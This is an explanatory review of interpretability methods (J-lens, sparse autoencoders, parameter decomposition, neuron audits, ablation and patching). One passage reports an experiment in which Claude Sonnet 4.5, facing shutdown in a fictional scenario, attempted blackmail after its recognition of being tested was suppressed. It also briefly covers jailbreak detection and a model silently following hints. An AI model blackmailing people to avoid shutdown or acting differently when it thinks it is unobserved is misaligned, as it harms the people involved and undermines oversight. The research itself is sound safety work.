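On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly require recall, the probes and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, long before the monitor could identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose, averaged across stages, was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the mismatch was smaller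 on the harder questions but still present. On the easier set, the answer was readable early in the full DeepSeek-R1, but accuracy started near chance for a 1.5-billion-parameter version.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing as though undecided after its activations strongly favour one answer. The word suggests pretence, which the measurements cannot establish, because someone who guesses correctly and then honestly checks the guess would produce the same early signal. There is also some evidence of real deliberation. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's confidence shifted a lot, although the results were inconsistent on whether they happened at the same moment as the shifts.

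The evidence that the model didn't need much of the text to reach its answer is stronger, because it doesn't come from the probe alone. When the model was forced to answer before finishing its reasoning, it usually chose the same option on easy questions. Stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

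### From the logit lens to the J-lens

A probe can find only what someone thought to label. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels and no training. It takes the output step that the model normally applies to the final state $h_L$ and applies it to an earlier state:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell)).$$

This can work because each layer only adds to the stream, so an intermediate state is a partly finished version of the final one. But it assumes that a given direction stands for the same word at every layer, which is often false in earlier layers. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer by training it to match the model's final output. But the correction may predict the likely answer from early signs instead of showing what the state currently holds.

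Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, at Anthropic. Instead of training a correction, they measure how the later layers respond to small changes in the state:

1. Run the model on a prompt, and choose a layer $\ell$ and a position $t$.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to each entry of $h_{\ell,t}$ would change each entry of the final state, both at that position and at every later position $t'$. These slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian.
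3. Average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text to get one matrix for the layer:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t' \ge t}{\text{average}}\;\; \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

4. To read a new activation, multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the output layer as usual:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

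If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. To see how the two can differ, suppose a state has two numbers. The output layer takes the first as the score for "dog" and the second as the score for "cat", but the later layers swap them. For the state (3, 1), the logit lens gives "dog" the higher score. The Jacobian includes the swap, so the J-lens converts the state to (1, 3) and correctly gives "cat" the higher score.

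The averaging in step 3 separates a concept from its use in one prompt. When a prompt asks how many legs a spider has, strengthening the model's representation of "spider" should mainly make "8" more likely. Across many different texts, strengthening it most consistently makes the model more likely to write "spider" at some point. Including later positions also helps, because a concept may affect words beyond the next one. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball", which is unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to come up later.

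Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Answering each prompt required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered this concept most often in every set. The tuned lens predicted the model's next word best and the J-lens predicted it worst, which suggests that a readout's agreement with the final output is a poor test of how well it shows the model's intermediate steps.

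### What Claude can report and reason with

The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues call the states that can be built from a few of these directions, typically up to 25, the J-space. It accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. They claim that this small part works like the "global workspace" in neuroscience, a theory that the brain makes a few selected pieces of information available to many specialised processes at once. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

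The first experiments tested what the model can report. When the researchers asked it to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" appeared near the top of its J-lens readout just before it answered "Soccer". They then replaced the activation's component along the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount of "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". Such swaps are a form of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its activations. To test whether the J-space had more effect on the answer than the rest of the representation, they split the model's full representation of a concept into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The part inside accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance, but swapping it brought the new word into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

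The model could also hold something in the J-space while writing about something else. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, it copied the sentence, and the J-lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. The model represented a topic less when told to ignore it than when told to focus on it, but more than when nobody had mentioned it.

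The most important experiments tested whether the model reasons with these contents. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model represented "spider" in its middle layers and answered 8. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this one, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer, and that the swaps didn't work simply because the "ant" direction contains some "6".

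A related test shows that most of a successful probe's direction can have little direct effect on the model's answer. For 90 two-step prompts, the researchers built a probe for the unspoken concept from average activations and split its direction into a part inside the J-space (10–15% of its variance) and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-space contents at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%.

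A model can use one concept for many purposes. The same swap from France to China changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. But across a wider set of countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of them may not correspond to single words.

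Some tasks don't use the J-space. Researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said French when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was readable from the activations in all three tasks, but the model relied on that representation only in the first two.

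Removing the strongest J-space contents at every position also affected some tasks much more than others. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were nearly unaffected. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. Written steps seem to hold some of the intermediate results that the model would otherwise hold internally, which fits the finding in *Reasoning Theater* that chains of thought matter more on hard questions.

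### Is it a workspace, and is it conscious?

Access consciousness means that information is available for reasoning, report and controlling action. Philosophers distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like to be in a state. Gurnee and colleagues make claims only about access consciousness and take no position on phenomenal consciousness.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems, separate three versions of the claim about access. The weakest is that the model has a set of representations that it can report and reason with. A stronger version is that these representations also form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that govern which ones enter and what effects they have. The strongest is that the stream has the full structure of a global workspace,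 which broadcasts its contents to many specialised modules. They find strong evidence for the set and suggestive evidence for the stream, but no demonstration that the modules exist. They also point out that the J-lens selects directions for their effect on later output, which makes it less surprising that those directions are influential.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, objected that an early draft had not shown "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of a content into the workspace. Anthropic's researchers then fed the model blends of two country names. In early layers the activation smoothly followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network it settled near one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache call the overall finding a landmark. They also list differences between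 the model and human minds, including that the model has no body, no lasting memories of events, and no activity that continues without input.

The implications for experience depend on one's theory of consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it enter the workspace. Butlin and colleagues modestly raise their estimate of the chance of phenomenal consciousness but remain "highly uncertain", because it might require a living body or some other condition that language models don't meet.

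In one experiment, removing part of Claude's J-space made its descriptions of its own stream of consciousness flatter and more mechanical. The removal had the same effect when Claude described the feelings of a person opening a letter. The J-space therefore contributes to writing about experience in general, and the result does not show that Claude has experiences.

### How far can the readout be trusted?

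Nanda and two of his students tried to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the tests on translation and misspelt words worked. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is less capable. On two-step facts, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that these facts were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris lie close together in the model's representations. He accepts that models have some kind of working memory but does not accept every detail of the original account.

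Nanda is more doubtful about an experiment on blackmail. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-lens readout. After the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. They conclude that recognising the test had helped to restrain it. Nanda worries that the removal may partly have stopped the model from writing words such as "test", and what a model writes affects what it does next.

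Nanda expects the J-lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model than for confirming them. In the comments on Nanda's *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), a reader reported a small trial whose result fits this expectation. The J-lens scored 0.746 at detecting when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had silently followed a hint, while a method based on word frequencies scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

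A J-lens readout is also only a list of words. It may include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them or what computation produced them. Methods that train a language model to describe activations in sentences can express more, but they require more compute and their descriptions are more likely to include invented details. Gurnee and colleagues add that they cannot make sense of some readouts, and that in roughly the first third of the network they cannot tell whether the J-space is empty or the lens is failing.

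The vocabulary limits what the lens can show. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, can appear only as two separate words. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and on ambiguous sentences Nanda's team found tokens meaning "what does it mean" in the readout. Steering against these tokens made the model more likely to miss a pun or fail to continue a rhyme. Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies represent the same concept, but a lens with one direction per token can't show it because those vocabularies have no single token for it.

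## Into which parts should a model be divided?

The J-lens can show only vocabulary tokens because it has one direction per token. Other methods are limited in a similar way, because an explanation can refer only to the parts that researchers have divided the model into. If the parts are whole layers, the explanation can locate a computation but not describe it. If they are single weights, it may need millions of terms. Ideally, each part would do one thing that a person can describe, and only a few parts would matter for any one output. Researchers have looked for such parts among neurons, among directions in activation space, and in the weights.

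### Neurons with several meanings

Neurons are the obvious place to start because the network is already divided into them. Early studies of image classifiers found many neurons that responded to one recognisable thing, but others, called polysemantic neurons, responded to seemingly unrelated things. The most famous of these, in the classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

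The leading explanation for polysemanticity has been superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition is only one possible cause of the polysemanticity we observe. For example, a network could store two features in two neurons, with the features' directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

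### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model must store three features in an activation with only two entries. It can give them directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The overlap of each pair of directions, $d_i \cdot d_j$, is −0.5. The model stores the active features as the sum of their directions, $h$. It reads feature $i$ by computing $d_i \cdot h$ and setting negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU.

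| Active features | Activation $h$ | Raw readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

One active feature can be recovered perfectly, two can be recovered only at half strength, and three cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. Language plausibly meets this condition, since most passages have nothing to do with spiders, Rugby or the year 1959. A residual stream with thousands of dimensions also has room for a great many directions that overlap by much less than 0.5.

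The two neurons are a poor guide to what this model represents. The first goes up for feature 1 and down for the other two, and the second goes up for feature 2 and down for feature 3. Anyone who knew the three directions could describe the activation easily, but in a real model nobody knows them in advance.

### Learning a dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to find such directions from a large collection of recorded activations. It turns an activation $h$ into a longer list of numbers $f$, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

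$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The entries of $f$ are called latents, and there are often tens of thousands of them. Each has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, so the reconstruction $\hat h$ is a sum of the active latents' directions plus a constant. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

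The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises active latents and pushes most of them to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the latents smaller and the columns longer.

$\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Suppose an activation contains a single feature of strength $s$, and the SAE has the right direction for it. The loss is then $(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = \max(0,\, s - \lambda/2)$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the SAE assigns 0.9 to a feature of strength 1 and 0 to a feature of strength 0.05. A larger $\lambda$ gives shorter descriptions that leave out more. Some later designs avoid this shrinkage by keeping only the $k$ largest latents, but researchers still have to choose $k$.

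The penalty can also favour the wrong parts. In the example above, features 1 and 2 at full strength add up to a vector of length 1. An SAE could describe this vector with two latents, for a penalty of $2\lambda$, or with a single latent that points halfway between them, for a penalty of $\lambda$. If the two features often occur together, the SAE may learn a latent for "red triangle" rather than one for "red" and one for "triangle". A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several narrower ones. The list of parts therefore depends partly on settings the researcher chose.

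An SAE's latents come without labels, so researchers usually collect the passages on which a latent is most active and have a language model describe what they have in common. They then score the description by how well another model can use it to predict where the latent will be active in new text. The average score can be misleading because it weights all latents equally, so one that is always active and has no clear meaning counts only as much as one that is almost never active. High scores are also not enough to show that the latents are real features, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for SAEs of trained networks and of networks with random weights.

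### From states to steps

An SAE describes a state but not how the network gets from one state to the next. A transcoder is a variant that describes a step. It reads the input $x$ to a layer's MLP and tries to predict the MLP's output:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat y \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

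The equations have the same form as before, but each latent now stands for a small rule that adds one direction to the residual stream when the input contains another. Researchers build attribution graphs by replacing the MLPs with transcoders and following these rules from layer to layer.

Attention is harder to replace because it moves information between positions. To cover all of GPT-2, *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) uses one kind of transcoder for the MLPs, another for the queries and keys that determine where a head attends, and a third for the values the head passes on.

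Neither kind of dictionary reproduces the network exactly. For an SAE, the true activation is $h = \hat h + e$, and the latents describe only the reconstruction $\hat h$, so the explanation leaves out the error $e$. Researchers can add $e$ back to make the model behave normally, but then part of the computation depends on a vector that nobody has explained.

A small error can still be important. In Claude, the J-space part of a concept's representation affected the answer far more than the rest did, but a loss based on squared distance would give that part little weight.

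### Do SAEs find useful concepts?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so an SAE's latents can't be checked against one. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore asked whether SAEs could help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight chat model.

SAEs were expected to have an advantage when the prompts changed. An ordinary linear probe uses every entry of the activation and may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few latents should have to rely on the main concepts, which ought to carry over to new kinds of prompts.

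The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, text designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. The test set used jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as counting the words or repeating the text in capitals.

Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. Probes that used a single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the reconstruction $\hat h$ also did significantly worse on new prompts than one trained on $h$, so some of the relevant information was in the reconstruction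 error.

The SAEs did help to clean the data by revealing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods without SAEs can find such flaws about as well, and that adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority, but they still considered SAEs useful for exploring a model and suggesting hypotheses.

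Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment did not test whether SAEs find the right parts. He argued that even a perfect decomposition might not make sparse probes generalise better, because the best classifier may need many concepts. He also argued that using a probe only as a classifier is not really interpretability, since nobody looks at what the probe has learned. In his view, the result counts more against interpretability in general for this task than against SAEs in particular. Another commenter noted that the model's concept may differ slightly from "harmful intent" as people label it. If so, a method that found the model's concept would do worse than a probe trained on the labels.

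Marks sees more promise in cases where no labelled data can isolate the unwanted concept. He and his colleagues used SAE latents, but no gender labels, to remove gender information from a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. But he conceded that deleting gendered words also works well there, so the task was easier than he had thought.

The DeepMind side replied that the probe result was only one of their reasons. Other practical tests had failed, and SAEs had shown further problems, including missing features and latents that don't activate on inputs where they should. Both sides largely agreed that an SAE is a useful way to group activations but does not recover the model's one true set of concepts.

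SAEs are still widely used on those terms. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, now lists SAEs for several recent open models. These include Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and transcoders that DeepMind's own team made for Gemma 3.

### Dividing the weights

The weights would be hard to interpret even with a perfect dictionary of features. In the three-feature example, suppose one component writes feature 1 and a later component reads feature 2. The two features' directions overlap by −0.5, so the first component affects the second even if the connection isn't useful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such connections interference weights when they don't help the model. They can be large, and someone studying the weights may mistake them for part of a mechanism.

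Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves, and judges each piece by its effect on the model's output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that a transcoder's rules are hard to relate to the original weights because they have a different mathematical form. It is then difficult to know which weights to edit for a precise effect. Their method instead writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple ones, called subcomponents:

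$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W x \approx \sum_c U_c\,(V_c \cdot x).$$

Each subcomponent measures how much of the direction $V_c$ the input contains and writes that amount of $U_c$. An extra term holds whatever is left of $W$, so the pieces always add up to the original weights.

There are infinitely many ways to divide a matrix like this. The standard one, singular value decomposition, uses directions at right angles, so it could not recover three features at 120 degrees to each other. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the first method of this kind, adds that singular value decomposition handles only one layer at a time, while a mechanism may span several. Bushnaq and colleagues allow more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. They look for a division in which as few subcomponents as possible matter for any one input,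 and removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output nearly unchanged.

To train for this, the method estimates an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a number between $g_c(x)$ and 1 and penalises any change in the model's output. If $g_c(x)$ is 0, the method may remove any fraction of that subcomponent.

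*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) picked the multipliers at random. The 2026 method, VPD, searches for the multipliers that do the most damage, which is a much stricter test. Suppose there are 10,000 supposedly unneeded subcomponents, and removing any one of them shifts a score by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, upwards for half and downwards for the rest. Removing a random half typically shifts the score by about $50\varepsilon$, because most of the effects cancel. Removing only the 5,000 whose removal raises the score shifts it by $5{,}000\varepsilon$. Random tests could easily miss that these subcomponents matter together.

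Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD reproduced the model more accurately than transcoders with standard training did for the same number of active parts. Its parts were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders' and less prone to splitting. It also worked on attention layers, where single subcomponents typically spanned several heads. One pair of subcomponents, for instance, detects "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". The researchers also used their understanding of the subcomponents to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, and the edits had predictable effects.

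In their online summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the developers call the approach more or less ready for models people care about. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that other researchers have examined neuron by neuron, is nearly 500 times as large as the model they decomposed, so this is a forecast. A commenter on the summary also points out that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer that are all active on every token, because it relies on different inputs using different parts of the model.

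### Training a model to have legible parts

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid the problem by training models that are easier to divide. If superposition arises because each neuron is connected to almost everything, a network with very few connections should have less of it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

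They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other part was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance, so the model also needed it.

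The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, few enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first layer detects that a string has opened, and another is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the type of closing mark.

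Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding tokens. A high average indicates a list within a list. The researchers therefore predicted that long lists would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The model did fail on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) divides models further, into individual weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

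Gao and colleagues say that weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the best models. The researchers also had difficulty keeping these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A sparse model might still serve as a readable stand-in for an ordinary one. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer, but they describe those results as preliminary.

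### Were neurons legible all along?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that most of this effort rests on a misreading. He had helped discover the early examples of polysemantic neurons while at OpenAI. He now thinks that the network's neurons are its natural parts, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1.

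Cammarata starts with the original examples. The neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In another well-known case, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there to recover later. Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination, so there is no evidence that the network stored anything.

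He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the original's last-layer neurons had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% of the new version's were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a neuron covered a broader category, such as many kinds of car, rather than a mixture of unrelated things. Under the superposition hypothesis, we would expect more unrelated mixtures in models with fewer neurons, so this is probably his best evidence, although it concerns image models.

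Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated study that he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. He says many apparent mixtures are branches of one idea. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

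Cammarata warns against taking the percentages as precise. They depend on which activations one considers too weak to include, and on what one counts as a single job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly for voyages in general and steam engines. Including these weak activations makes the neuron look broader, though not necessarily less coherent. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He has also acknowledged that some people have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

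The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to judge whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

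Whether a neuron has a single meaning also depends on whether we judge it by what activates it or by what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that helps the model produce "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The neuron responds to unrelated inputs but has the same effect on the output. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that much of the disagreement comes from such differences in criteria, since a unit can pass one test for having a single meaning and fail another.

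Cammarata's critics doubt how much his findings change. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, and Nanda found it interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. His estimate does not directly contradict the audit, because one can label most of a model's neurons without knowing how they work together. For example, identifying the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B did not by itself explain how they add.

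The number of neurons involved also matters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation of one token's prediction that names 286,000 parts is long, even if every part has a clear label. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% claim, but plans to.

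SAEs do not necessarily give shorter explanations, however. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of parts as SAE latents. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which has to carry everything the layers pass on, but not among MLP neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. She notes that VPD, which she helped to develop, produced fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are neurons. If she is right, researchers could interpret the MLPs neuron by neuron but would still need learned directions for the residual stream.

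In practical tests, neurons have done fairly well without any extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. The neurons also detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE latents also did less well than such classifiers in the DeepMind study.

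Most of these measurements are averages over ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that the field originally aimed to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A count of neurons by main role would list this one under Colorado, and an investigator who relied on that label would misinterpret the neuron whenever the text was about tornadoes.

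## How can one show that an internal part caused an output?

A label such as "Colorado" describes when a neuron is active, not what its activity does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes have the same limitation, since they detect correlations in activations rather than causes. Researchers therefore usually test an internal explanation by intervention, changing the part while the model is running and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The swap from "spider" to "ant" in Claude was such a test, as was Anthropic's check of how a model gets from Dallas to the capital of Texas.

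Unlike leave-one-out retraining, an intervention compares two runs of the same trained network. Without random sampling, the runs are repeatable, so any difference between them is caused by the intervention. Testing a component also takes one extra run instead of retraining. However, the result does not show how training produced the component, and the intervention may put the model in a state it would never reach on its own.

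### Removing a part

Ablation removes a component's contribution and lets the rest of the run continue. Researchers can set the component's output to zero, to its average, or to its value on unrelated text. The choice matters because zero may be an unusual value. If a component always adds roughly the same constant, and later layers depend on that constant, zeroing the component disrupts those layers even when the component has nothing to do with the task.

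An ablation can also have too little effect. In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then studied single attention heads on general text. They compared each head's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the head's own output adds to the score, or logit, of the correct next token. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they ablate the head. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

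Part of this compensation is simple arithmetic. Before the output step, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

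Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of the self-repair they measured. Neurons in later layers account for some of the rest. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model predicted better without the head.

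A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing. Researchers can also measure the direct effect, or freeze the later components at their original values so that they cannot compensate. Both remedies are incomplete, because a component may act through later components, and freezing them hides that effect too. Self-repair remains a problem in recent work, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) lists it among the limitations of its test.

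### Copying a state between runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure for activation patching:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

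The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The share of the effect that the patch restores is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 75\%.$$

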